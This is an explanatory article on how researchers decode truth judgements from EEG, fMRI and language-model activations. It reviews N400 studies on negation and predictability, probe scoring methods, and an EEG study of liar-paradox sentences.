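# Decoding Judgements of Truth and Belief from Brain Activity and Language Models

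## What is being decoded, and from what

Decoding a judgement of truth means working out, from a recording of a person's brain activity or from the numbers inside a language model, whether that person or model takes a sentence to be true. For example, a researcher might show "The Sun is a planet" to a volunteer who is wearing scalp electrodes or lying in a scanner, or feed it to a language model (a program that predicts text, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). The researcher then tries to predict from the recorded activity alone whether the answer is "true" or "false". The statistical methods are much the same in both cases. It is harder to tell what a successful prediction is based on, because several things normally occur together when someone reads a sentence, and any of them might affect the recorded activity.

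### Four things that can come apart

The truth value of "The Sun is a planet" is false because the Sun is a star, and it would still be false if everyone on Earth believed it. The German logician Gottlob Frege (1897) put this point strongly in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, where he held that what a sentence expresses does not belong to any individual mind, and that thinkers grasp it without producing it.

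For Frege, a judgement is a reader's inward recognition that what a sentence expresses is true, and people can "think without making a judgement". Experiments need a slightly wider definition, because participants also reject sentences or fail to make up their minds. A truth judgement is therefore a reader's verdict on a sentence at a given moment, which can be true, false or undecided.

Beliefs last longer. Harry, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), continues to believe that plaid ties are hideous even though the thought crosses his mind only now and then. A state counts as a belief largely because of how it affects reasoning and action. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes believers as disposed to act as if the claim were true and to rely on it in further reasoning. Someone who believes that the Sun is a planet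 will include it when counting the planets, and will look for it in an astronomy book's chapter on planets.

A person can also believe something without ever having judged whether it is true. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, without storing that belief separately. Many people presumably believe in this way that the Sun is not a planet. If they first consider the question when an experimenter raises it, their brain activity may reflect a new inference more than the retrieval of an old belief.

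What a reader says can also differ from what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007) describes an assertion as a speech act that claims that something is true, and a lie as an insincere assertion. People can also believe something without asserting it. For example, a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to keep quiet. The table shows four cases for the statement "The Sun is a planet".

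| Case | Truth value | Judgement at that moment | Lasting belief | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake: a pupil misremembers a lesson | False | True | The Sun is a planet | "It's a planet" |
| Lie: an astronomer misleads a child | False | False | The Sun is a star | "It's a planet" |
| Guess: a quiz contestant has no idea | False | Undecided | None either way | "It's a planet" |
| Reading without judging: a proofreader checks the spelling | False | None | The Sun is a star | None |

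Guesses are difficult for experimenters because the contestant's answer looks exactly like the pupil's. Experimenters can look up a truth value and record an answer, but they have to infer the judgement and the belief. In *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data*, for instance, Douglas, Lau and colleagues (2013) showed volunteers about 180 statements per session, on subjects from arithmetic and geography to religion and ethics, and asked them to press one key for belief and another for disbelief. The label their classifier had to predict was the key pressed. If a volunteer is honest and attentive, the key is a good stand-in for the judgement, but it can introduce a confound, a factor that varies along with the label and could produce the decoder's success by itself. For example, if "believe" always goes with the right index finger, a decoder can score well by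 detecting the preparation of a finger movement.

For a language model, the label is usually either the truth value or the model's own answer. In a capable model the two agree most of the time, so they are hard to tell apart.

### Recording a brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp. According to the review *EEG-Informed fMRI*, these voltages come mainly from large populations of pyramidal cells in the cortex responding to incoming signals. The shape and orientation of these cells let their small contributions add up. EEG tracks the timing of this activity very precisely; Douglas and colleagues took a reading from each of 256 electrodes every four milliseconds. It locates the activity less precisely. Tissue and bone weaken the signal before it reaches the scalp, and each electrode sums over roughly 10 square centimetres, according to *Social Cognition in Schizophrenia*.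 Because the sources lie in three dimensions and the electrodes cover only a surface, different sets of sources can also produce the same scalp pattern.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygenation rather than electrical activity. Active neurons draw in oxygenated blood, which produces the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal that the scanner detects. According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*, this signal peaks four to five seconds after the neural activity and takes about another ten to settle. A volunteer can therefore read a short sentence, judge it and press a key before the signal from the first word peaks. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, volunteers worked at their own pace and sometimes gave both kinds of answer within a single scan, so the researchers kept only trials from runs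 of two or more identical answers. This meant discarding about a third of the data.

fMRI has much finer spatial resolution than EEG, but it is still coarse. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success* (Weldon and Olman, 2020) gives the usual size of a voxel, the small cube that yields one reading, as 2 to 4 millimetres a side, and the density of the cortex as roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. A 3-millimetre voxel full of cortex therefore contains about 1.35 million neurons. The strongest scanners in regular research use can reduce the side to 0.8 millimetres, but each voxel would still contain about 25,000 neurons.

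Both signals are small relative to the noise, so researchers traditionally average the responses to many sentences of one kind. They align the recordings to the moment of presentation and take the mean at each time point. Averaging reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of trials. *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring* applies this rule to recordings during surgery, where the first average may take 300 trials. In EEG, the result is called an event-related potential. The N400, a deflection much studied in reading research, is a feature of such averages. The fMRI counterpart is a contrast, the difference in signal between two conditions.

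Averaging assumes that the same response occurs on every trial and that only the noise varies. Skukies, Schepers and Ehinger (2025) explain in *Brain responses vary in duration* that this assumption can mislead because reaction times often differ between conditions, and brain responses can stretch or shrink with them. If people take longer to reject a sentence than to accept it, the two averages may differ only because of that difference in timing.

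Predicting a single trial is harder than finding a difference between averages. Suppose that at one electrode, at one moment, true sentences evoke a voltage 2 microvolts higher than false ones on average, and that each trial has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts. Averaging 400 trials of each kind reduces the noise in each average to 10/√400 = 0.5 microvolts, which makes the difference clear. But on a single trial, the best guess from that voltage is right only about 54% of the time. A well-established average effect may therefore be nearly useless for telling how a particular person judged a particular sentence. Decoders try to improve accuracy by combining many electrodes, time points or voxels.

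### Inside a language model

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. At this stage the vector for "bat" is the same whether the word means a cricket bat or the animal.

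The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, or layers. In each block, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and another step transforms the result. If "baseball" occurred earlier in the text, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features as it passes through the blocks. After the last block, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

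The numbers at each stage are the model's activations. In a model with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the block outputs alone contain 32 × 6 × 4,096 = 786,432 activations for the six tokens of "The Sun is a planet." (the full stop is a token). Researchers rarely use them all. They often use one layer's activations at the last word or the full stop, because a token's vector can draw only on the text up to that point, so earlier vectors can't reflect the whole sentence.

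### From patterns to predictions

Methods for classifying such numbers came from brain research. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the standard procedure for fMRI, called multivariate pattern analysis. The researcher chooses a brain region and treats each voxel in it as one dimension, so a trial with 500 voxels becomes a single point in a 500-dimensional space. A linear classifier then searches for a flat boundary that separates most trials of one kind from most trials of the other.

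The pattern of activity across voxels can distinguish true sentences from false ones even when the region's average activity does not. For example, if a true sentence evokes readings of 3 and 1 in two voxels, and a false one evokes 1 and 3, the mean is 2 in both cases, so comparing means shows no difference. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives 2 for the true sentence and -2 for the false one.

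A probe does the same with a model's activations. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the idea to neuroscience papers of the 2000s and date its arrival in work on artificial networks to about 2016. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

*score* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". With activations of 2 and −1, weights of 0.5 and 1, and a constant of 0.3, the score is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0.3 = 0.3, so the prediction is "true". Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the predictions fit a set of labelled sentences as well as possible. Together, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers have several methods for choosing it.

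One reason to keep the probe simple is that a powerful probe can compute the answer itself. Neuroscientists speak of "decoding from the retina": the light falling on the eye already contains enough information to identify a face, but nobody concludes that the retina recognises faces. The problem is acute for text, because a sufficiently elaborate classifier, trained on enough facts, could classify "The Sun is a planet" as false from the words alone. Its success would then reveal nothing about the model under study. Another proposed reason is that a linear probe approximates what the next stage of processing could easily use. Ivanova and colleagues accept this only as a rough guide, since both neurons and the layers of a language model combine their inputs nonlinearly.

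However, using a simple classifier does not establish what it has found. Ritchie and colleagues warn that a linear decoder has a good chance of exploiting any information that distinguishes the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. A high score also does not mean that truth accounts for much of the activity, because a decoder can succeed using only a tiny part of a recording.

Models provide much better data than brains do. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trying out neuroscience's methods on artificial networks because researchers can observe and manipulate them perfectly. Anyone with access to a model's weights can record every unit, and running the same text again gives the same activations, apart from rounding differences, so researchers don't need to average over repetitions. An fMRI researcher gets one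 delayed number for about a million neurons. The difference matters most when a decoder fails. If it fails on brain data, the information may have been there at a scale too fine for the scanner. All of a model's activations are available, so either the information is absent or the fault lies with the probe, the labels or the choice of layer.

### Scoring a decoder

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, so 140 correct out of 200 is 70%. It has to be compared with the chance level, which is the score a decoder could reach with no information from the recording. With 100 true and 100 false sentences, the chance level is 50%. But if volunteers answer "true" to 160 of 200 sentences, a decoder trying to predict their answers can get 80% by always predicting "true". Scores also vary by luck. On 200 balanced trials, blind guessing scores between about 43% and 57% nineteen times out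 of twenty.

Many papers on language models report the AUROC instead (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the decoder scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two true sentences score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true sentence scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC does not depend on the cut-off. A probe that gives every true sentence 0.4 and every false one 0.3 has an AUROC of 1.0, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it labels every sentence false and is right only half the time on a balanced set.

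A decoder with many weights can fit chance patterns in its training data, so researchers test it on trials it was not trained on. Cross-validation does this without wasting data. With 180 trials and ten folds, the researcher trains the decoder on 162 trials, tests it on the remaining 18, repeats this until every trial has been used once for testing, and averages the ten scores. How trials are assigned to folds can matter, because a decoder trained on "The Sun is a planet" may succeed on "The Sun is a planet, not a star" by recognising a near-duplicate.

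Cross-validation tests a decoder on unseen examples of the same kind as its training data. Transfer is how well it does on a different kind. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* includes a transfer test for emotion, with training on bodies and testing on voices. For truth, a researcher might train a decoder on sentences about geography and test it on arithmetic. If it scores 90% on unseen geography sentences and 55% on arithmetic, it has probably learned something specific to the geography set. Good transfer is better evidence that a decoder tracks truth, but a confound can transfer too. If the true sentences are more familiar than the false ones in both sets, a decoder that detects familiarity will also do well on both.

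## True or merely expected: evidence from EEG

Like familiarity, expectedness can mislead a decoder. After "The Sun is a", most readers expect the word "star", which also makes the sentence true. If the brain responds differently to "planet", that may be because the sentence is false, or only because another word seemed more likely. EEG researchers have been trying to separate these two explanations since the early 1980s, mostly by using sentences that contain the word "not".

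### The N400

*Reading Senseless Sentences* (Kutas and Hillyard, 1980) described the N400, the brain response at the centre of this work. Volunteers read 160 seven-word sentences at one word per second. A random quarter of the sentences ended in a word that did not belong. These endings were moderately odd for one group of volunteers ("He took a sip from the waterfall") and very odd for another ("He took a sip from the transmitter"). The researchers subtracted the average recording for ordinary endings from the average for odd endings. The result was a negative wave that began about 250 milliseconds after the final word appeared and peaked at about 400.

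The very odd endings produced a larger wave than the moderately odd ones. The larger wave reached 9.6 microvolts at the central electrode, and all 12 volunteers in that group showed it. A third group saw sensible endings in unusually large type, which produced a positive wave instead, so the N400 is not a general reaction to surprise. These results had little to do with truth, because nobody could check whether an unnamed man had sipped from a transmitter.

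Ordinary words produce an N400 too. It is large by default and shrinks as a word becomes more predictable, according to *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024). The traditional measure of predictability is cloze probability, the share of people who supply a given word when asked to fill a gap in a sentence. If 70 out of 100 people complete "I take coffee with cream and" with "sugar", the word's cloze probability is 70%.

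Researchers still disagree about what produces the N400. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes the two main accounts. In the first, the N400 reflects the difficulty of integrating a word into the preceding context. In the second, it reflects how much of the word's meaning still has to be activated when the word arrives, beyond what the context has already activated. Neither account requires the reader to judge whether the sentence is true.

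### Four sentences about robins

In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed people simple sentences in three parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and asked them to indicate by hand whether each was true or false. Later papers usually explain the design with sentences about robins. The table gives the predictions of two hypotheses, one that the N400 depends on whether the sentence is true and the other that it depends on how well the last noun fits the first.

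| Sentence | Truth value | N400 if it tracks truth | N400 if it tracks fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | True | Small | Small |
| A robin is a tree | False | Large | Large |
| A robin is not a bird | False | Large | Small |
| A robin is not a tree | True | Small | Large |

Only the negated sentences can distinguish between the hypotheses, because the hypotheses make opposite predictions for them. An experimenter who used affirmative sentences alone could find a large, reliable difference between true and false sentences and still be wrong about its cause.

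Fischler and colleagues found the pattern in the last column. Between about 250 and 450 milliseconds after the final part of the sentence appeared, the voltage was more negative for false affirmative sentences and for true negated ones. A decoder trained on this difference in affirmative sentences would label true negated sentences false and false negated sentences true, so on an equal mix of all four kinds it would do no better than guessing.

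To explain this, the researchers proposed that a reader of "A robin is not a tree" first considers "A robin is a tree", finds that it clashes with what they know, and only then applies the "not". Response times in such tasks fit this account. People take longer to reject a false affirmative sentence than to accept a true one, but they take longer to accept a true negated sentence than to reject a false one. If this account is right, people do judge whether the sentence is true, but the N400 occurs too early to reflect that judgement.

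*Multivariate pattern analysis of EEG reveals nuanced impact of negation* (He, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a decoder could transfer between affirmative and negated sentences of this kind. Activity in the N400 window was comparable for both. In a later window, around 600 milliseconds, negated sentences produced a distinct pattern, but only where the material called for a judgement of truth. This would be expected if "not" takes effect late, though the extra work of processing a negation might also explain it.

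### False but sensible

"A robin is a tree" is an extreme falsehood, since anyone who knows what the words mean can reject it. Hagoort and colleagues (2004) wanted falsehoods that people could detect only by knowing facts about the world. In their experiment, which *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* summarises, Dutch volunteers read versions of a sentence saying that Dutch trains are yellow, white or sour "and very crowded". Dutch people know that their trains are yellow, so they can tell that the "white" version is false, even though a train could be white. The "sour" version makes no sense, because trains don't have a taste.

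Across 30 people and 40 sentences of each kind, "white" produced a clear N400 effect compared with "yellow". The effect began no later than that of "sour" and was only slightly smaller. Factual knowledge therefore affects the response to a word within about 400 milliseconds, which counts against the idea that readers work out what a sentence means before checking it against the facts. The false and nonsensical sentences did differ in their EEG rhythms. "Sour" strengthened slow oscillations of 4 to 7 cycles per second, while "white" produced a peak at around 40 cycles per second. The EEG may therefore reflect the difference between falsehood and nonsense, but in these rhythms rather than in the N400.

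None of these results shows that the N400 depends on whether a sentence is true. People who have spent years looking at yellow trains will also expect the word "yellow", so the comparison with "white" cannot separate truth from expectation, and neither can the first two robin sentences.

### When "not" has a point

People normally use "not" to deny something that a listener might have believed, as in "A whale is not a fish". "A robin is not a tree" sounds odd because hardly anyone would think that a robin is a tree. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, proposed that this oddity might explain the earlier results. They wrote 320 sets of four sentences and kept 240 after a rating test. In half of these sets the negation was natural ("With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous"), and in the other half it was pointless ("Bulletproof vests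 aren't very dangerous"). Raters gave the true negated sentences similar scores for truth, 4.52 out of 5 in the natural half and 4.77 in the pointless half, but very different scores for naturalness, 3.90 and 1.93.

The 24 students in the analysis read for meaning and did not have to judge anything true or false. In the natural sets, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, whether or not the sentence contained "not". The choice of word can't explain this difference, because "safe" makes the scuba sentence true without "not" and false with it. In the pointless sets, false words again produced a larger N400 in the affirmative sentences, but in the negated sentences true and false words produced N400s of about the same size.

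So negation can affect the N400, at least in a suitable sentence. It is much less clear whether truth does. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" is true, yet "dangerous" produced about as large a response there as a false word. Nieuwland and Kuperberg point out that readers are more likely to see a word such as "comfortable" or "cheap" after "Bulletproof vests aren't very". By the same reasoning, "dangerous" may have been both true and expected in the scuba sentence. The naturalness ratings can't rule this out, because the raters were told to mark false sentences as unnatural.

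They also tentatively suggest why the robin sentences gave different results. "Robin" is much more closely associated with "bird" than with "tree", and this may have outweighed everything else. "Safe" and "dangerous" probably differ less in their association with bulletproof vests.

The N400 does not always respond to negation, even when the negation is useful. In *Informative Use of Negation*, people guessed the meanings of invented words, so a sentence like "A crilge is not a fish" could correct a wrong guess, but the N400 did not change with the negation. Time may also matter. *Dogs Cannot Bark* (Herbert and Kübler, 2011) describes an experiment in which people read a negated sentence and then saw a picture. When the picture followed after 300 milliseconds, the N400 depended on association, as in the robin sentences, but after 1,500 milliseconds it depended on truth. The longer delay may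 have given readers time to work out what the picture ought to show.

The most direct test varied truth and predictability separately. In a series of experiments, Spychalska, Haase and Werning (2025), in *To predict or not to predict*, had people check sentences against pictures. They varied how many continuations the context allowed, so that readers could predict a particular word only some of the time. False sentences produced a larger N400 than true ones when the context pointed to one word, but a smaller one when it left several possibilities open. Both results held for affirmative and negated sentences, although the sizes of the effects differed. This reversal is hard to explain if the N400 tracks truth, because the difference between true and false sentences should then have kept the same direction.

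*The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts* (Farshchi, 2026) reports preliminary data from only 15 people that fit this picture. After a passage about a patient deeply asleep following surgery, the false sentence "the patient was not asleep" produced a larger N400 than the true sentence "the patient was not awake". The two adjectives are opposites from the same area of meaning, so a difference in association is unlikely to explain the result. But "not awake" also produced a larger N400 when the passage made it less predictable, even though it was still true.

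### Word probabilities from language models

Cloze probabilities are coarse, since a word that none of 30 people supplies gets a score of zero whether it is slightly unlikely or absurd. The probabilities from a language model are finer, and researchers usually convert them into surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability:

*surprisal* = −log₂ *P*(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

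Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, tested whether the N400 depends on prediction, on similarity of meaning between a word and its context, or on both. They measured predictability with surprisal from the language model GPT-3, and similarity with vectors based on which words tend to occur together. Surprisal accounted for several known N400 effects. The exact relationship between surprisal and the N400 is less settled. According to *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, an earlier study with the smaller model GPT-2 found that surprisal predicted the N400 better overall than raw probability, but raw probability explained some further variation and might work better for the more expected words.

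Surprisal also helps to separate the N400 from what follows it. *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025) compared surprisal from the speech model Qwen2-Audio with people's EEG. Higher surprisal went with a more negative voltage between 300 and 600 milliseconds (a coefficient of −0.50, p = 0.002), regardless of the experimental condition. The relationship between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds was not reliable (−0.22, p = 0.229). The standard errors were 0.16 and 0.18, so the difference between the two coefficients is suggestive at best.

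A model's surprisal could partly reflect truth, since people write many true sentences. A cleaner test would compare true and false endings with equal surprisal and see whether the N400 still differed.

### Is evaluation automatic?

If the EEG does show a verdict, it probably does so after the N400. Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013), in *Validating the truth of propositions*, looked for one and tested whether people form it without being asked. Participants read short true and false sentences, half of them negated, and then responded to the word "true" or "false" on the screen. Someone who has just judged a sentence false should respond faster to "false" than to "true". Other tasks mixed in with these put participants in one of two mindsets. One group had to decide whether sentences were true, while the other only had to compare sentences with each other.

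In the first group, responses were faster when the word matched the sentence's truth value, and false sentences produced a more negative voltage than true ones 500 to 1,000 milliseconds after the last word. Neither effect appeared in the second group. A mismatch between subject and object, as in the second and fourth robin sentences, enlarged the N400 in both groups. The researchers concluded that readers process word meanings automatically but evaluate truth only when their current task inclines them to do so.

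Herbert and Kübler found the same timing in their own experiment. Their 18 participants heard statements such as "dogs cannot bark" and "dogs cannot speak", and true and false statements produced different EEG responses at 600 to 1,000 milliseconds. The participants were all told to evaluate the statements, though, so the result doesn't show whether people do this unprompted.

The psychologists Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann dispute Daniel Gilbert's view that people understand a statement first and may or may not check it later. Their evidence comes from what they call the epistemic Stroop task, in which people read a statement word by word and say whether its last word is spelled correctly. The answer doesn't depend on whether the statement is true, yet people took longer to say that the spelling was right when the statement was false, as in "Soft soap is edible".

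Wiswede and colleagues have two objections. Deciding whether a spelling is correct or wrong may itself put people in an evaluative mindset. The statements also contained no negations, so people could have slowed down because the words fit together poorly, without judging whether the statement was true. The first objection seems hard to avoid in any task with a right and a wrong answer. The measures found no effect in Wiswede's second group, but they might have missed an evaluation that was weak or quickly abandoned.

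More recent work suggests that a conflict with their own opinions often slows people down. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) used the same kind of task in two experiments, with 84 and 226 participants, on claims about disputed subjects such as biofuels. When the claims suited the readers' views, "yes" responses took about as long for false claims as for true ones. False claims that went against their views did slow them down. A decoder trained on such responses with truth values as labels would learn from the wrong labels whenever a reader held a mistaken view.

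### True and false sentences in the scanner

fMRI is too slow to separate the N400 from a later verdict, but it can show where the brain works harder. Rudnicki and Łukowski (2019), in *Psychophysiological approach to the Liar paradox*, summarise a study by Marques and colleagues (2009), in which false sentences produced more activity than true ones in areas that are also active during demanding reasoning. Marques and colleagues interpreted this as the work of retrieving further information and finding that it contradicts the sentence. A reader of "The Sun is a planet" might, for example, recall that the Sun is a star.

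*Establishing propositional truth-value in counterfactual and real-world contexts during sentence comprehension* (Nieuwland, 2012) controlled for word association more strictly. Spanish volunteers read sentences that gave either a real consequence of a historical event (because NASA developed its Apollo Project, the first country on the moon was America) or an imagined one (if NASA had never developed it, the first country on the moon would have been Russia). Swapping the two countries makes both sentences false, so each country's name is the true word in one context and the false word in the other.

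In the 24 people analysed, false sentences of both types produced more activity than true ones in the inferior frontal gyri on both sides, and in other frontal, temporal and parietal areas. No area was significantly more active for true sentences. One region, at the lower edge of the right inferior frontal gyrus, responded more strongly to falsehood in the "if" sentences than in the "because" sentences. An earlier EEG study with the same material found identical N400 effects for the two types, so this difference probably arose after the N400.

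The volunteers may not have evaluated the sentences automatically, even though they did not have to judge them. After a third of the sentences, they had to answer a yes/no question about related facts, such as whether NASA has a headquarters in Houston, and this could easily have encouraged them to check what they read.

Expectedness is a problem here too. Nieuwland matched the "if" and "because" sentences with each other for predictability, but did not match true endings with false ones. In a pre-test, an average of 68% of people supplied the true word in the "if" sentences and 65% in the "because" sentences, so on average at most 32% and 35% can have supplied the false word. The extra activity may therefore partly reflect surprise at an unexpected word. Nieuwland also found no area that responded more to true sentences, but this is weak evidence that the brain has no distinct response to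 truth, because the study did not compare patterns of activity across voxels.

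## How the brain responds to liar sentences

In the experiments on robins and Dutch trains, anyone who knew the facts could say whether a sentence was true. A liar sentence, such as "This sentence is false," is harder to judge because it is about its own falsehood. Philosophers have disagreed about such sentences since antiquity, and one medieval answer is that they are simply false. Rudnicki and Łukowski tested whether readers' brains respond to them as they do to ordinary falsehoods. They measured the N400, a brain response that is larger when a word is harder to fit to its context.

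### The paradox and Buridan's solution

Let L be the sentence "L is false". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) derives a contradiction from it in a few steps:

1. Suppose L is true. Then things are as L says, so L is false.
2. Suppose L is false. That is what L says, so L is true.
3. L is therefore true if and only if it is false.
4. If every sentence is either true or false, L is both.

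Saying that L is neither true nor false avoids the contradiction for L, but not for "This sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it says. People can call the truthteller, "This sentence is true", either true or false without contradicting themselves, but nothing settles which is right.

Jean Buridan, who taught logic in Paris in the fourteenth century, rejected step 2. On his early view, every sentence signifies its own truth in addition to whatever else it says. L then amounts to the contradiction "L is true and L is false", so L is false. Its falsity doesn't make it true, because L also says that it is true, and it isn't.

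Buridan later gave up this version. Part of the argument against it, which Klima (2006) translates in *Logic without Truth*, is that "A man is an animal" is about men and animals, so it can't also signify that a certain sentence is true. In Buridan's final view, each sentence "virtually implies" a second sentence that calls the first one true, and the first is true only if the second is too. Rudnicki and Łukowski quote this later wording, but they summarise it as the principle that every sentence implicitly asserts its own truth, which is closer to the view Buridan abandoned. The difference matters for an experiment because readers presumably have to grasp what a sentence asserts to understand it, but a sentence can imply much that no reader works out.

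Critics, including the philosopher Stephen Read, object that the principle is ad hoc because it adds a claim to every sentence to deal with the few that refer to themselves. Buridan's defenders reply that the principle follows from a general account of truth, in which an affirmative sentence is true when its subject and predicate stand for the same thing. For example, "The Sun is a star" is true because "the Sun" stands for one of the things that "star" stands for.

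This reply is only partly convincing. If L is false, then "L" and "false" do stand for the same thing, so the general account makes L true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on medieval theories of such sentences, Buridan accepts that the two terms match and calls L false only because the implied second sentence fails. The extra requirement therefore changes the answer exactly where the general account gives the unwanted one. Klima argues that Buridan does not need a complete theory of truth, because his logic does not define valid inference in terms of truth. But Klima also concludes that the solution makes Buridan's logic inconsistent, although a postscript suggests a reading that might rescue it.

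Rudnicki and Łukowski hoped to answer the ad hoc charge with evidence. They reasoned that if readers take every sentence to assert its own truth, then "false", but not "true", should be an unexpected ending for "This sentence is…".

### The experiment

Thirty students at a university in Warsaw silently read 267 Polish sentences of eight types while a 64-channel EEG system recorded their brain activity. The table shows the researchers' English examples and the mean voltage for each type between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the last word appeared. A more negative number means a larger N400.

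| Sentence type | Example | Number of sentences | Mean N400 (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | This statement is false | 35 | −0.63 |
| Truthteller | This statement is true | 22 | −0.30 |
| Self-referential, false | This sentence is in German | 35 | −0.63 |
| Self-referential, true | This statement is in English | 35 | −0.16 |
| Self-referential, nonsensical | This phrase is wet | 35 | Not reported |
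| Ordinary, false | Sun is a planet | 35 | −0.52 |
| Ordinary, true | Sun is a star | 35 | −0.17 |
| Ordinary, nonsensical | Sun is a crime | 35 | Not reported |

The study includes self-referential sentences about languages because L is both self-referential and paradoxical, and comparing it only with "Sun is a star" would not separate the effects of these two properties. There were fewer truthtellers because the researchers wanted every sentence to be unique and ran out of Polish synonyms for "truth".

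Words appeared one at a time, each for 150 milliseconds plus 25 milliseconds per letter, with a 300-millisecond blank screen between words. The last word stayed up for 300 milliseconds, whatever its length. The students did not have to judge anything while reading. The first consent form described the study only as concerning "cognitive aspects of the natural language", to keep them from paying special attention to the paradoxes. Afterwards, they said whether they thought "This sentence is false" was false, true or neither, and whether they had known of the liar paradox.

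Liar sentences produced a larger N400 than true self-referential sentences (*F*(1, 29) = 8.0, *p* = 0.008) but did not differ from false ones (*F* = 0.0, *p* = 0.98). Truthtellers differed from false self-referential sentences (*F* = 4.5, *p* = 0.042) but not reliably from true ones (*F* = 0.8, *p* = 0.38). The usual difference between true and false sentences appeared in both self-referential (*p* = 0.013) and ordinary sentences (*p* = 0.008).

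The effect size printed for the comparison of truthtellers with falsehoods is probably a misprint. Effect size here is the share of the relevant variation that the difference between sentence types accounts for, and in comparisons like these it equals *F*/(*F* + 29). This formula gives the printed values of 0.22 for *F* = 8.0 and 0.19 for *F* = 6.9. For truthtellers and falsehoods it gives 4.5/33.5 = 0.13, but the printed value is 0.24. One of the printed figures must be wrong, and it is probably the effect size, because the *p* value of 0.042 fits *F* = 4.5. The printed effect size makes this difference look like the largest in the set, when it is the weakest of the four significant ones. It would no longer be significant after a strict correction for making six comparisons, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083. The difference between liar sentences and true ones would still be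 significant, but only just.

### From "same N400" to "perceived as false"

Rudnicki and Łukowski conclude that people perceive the liar sentence as they perceive any false sentence. This conclusion follows only if the two N400s are the same, the meaning of the liar sentence produced its N400, and an N400 of this size indicates perceived falsehood.

The researchers call the responses to liar sentences and falsehoods "statistically identical", but they tested only for a difference, and failing to find one does not establish equality. Their figures roughly show how large a difference they could have missed. Liar sentences and true self-referential sentences differed by 0.47 microvolts, with *F* = 8.0. The square root of *F* is the difference divided by its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.47/2.83 = 0.17 microvolts. If the comparison with falsehoods was about as noisy, its 95%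 confidence interval runs from roughly −0.35 to +0.35 microvolts. The liar response could therefore have differed from the response to falsehoods by up to three-quarters of the gap between true and false.

The appendix also reports that the negative deflection began around 100 milliseconds after the last word for liar sentences and around 190 for false ones. These times come from looking at the averaged waves, without a statistical test, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the two responses are not identical, but 100 milliseconds is very early for a reader to have understood the whole sentence. A difference in the words themselves, such as their length or familiarity, is a more likely cause. The appendix adds that liar sentences had the highest N400, which doesn't match the equal means in the table. The description may refer to peaks at certain electrodes, while the table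 averages over 200 milliseconds.

The main problem for the second premise is that every liar sentence ended in "false" or a synonym, while every truthteller ended in "true" or a synonym. "False" might produce a larger N400 than "true" even in sentences that contain no paradox, and the experiment had no such sentences. The paper also doesn't report a direct test of the difference between liar sentences and truthtellers, which was 0.33 microvolts.

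This objection seems unlikely to hold if the students learned what to expect from the experiment itself. They saw more liar sentences than truthtellers, so they should have expected "false" more often than "true" after "This sentence is…". But they also brought expectations from a lifetime of reading, in which "true" may well be the more common ending.

The third premise is doubtful too. Unexpected words and nonsense also produce a large N400, so a difference between liar sentences and true ones does not show that readers took the liar sentences to be false rather than just odd. Nonsensical sentences such as "This phrase is wet" would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers left them out of the analysis because the response to them peaked much later, at around 600 milliseconds.

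The students' opinions of the liar sentence also fail to support the premise. Eighteen called it false, five called it true and seven said neither, and their answers did not predict their EEG (*F*(2, 27) = 0.8, *p* = 0.46). If the N400 reflected perceived falsehood, the five who called the sentence true should have had a smaller one. With groups this small, though, the test could easily have missed such an effect, and the students gave their opinions only once, at the end.

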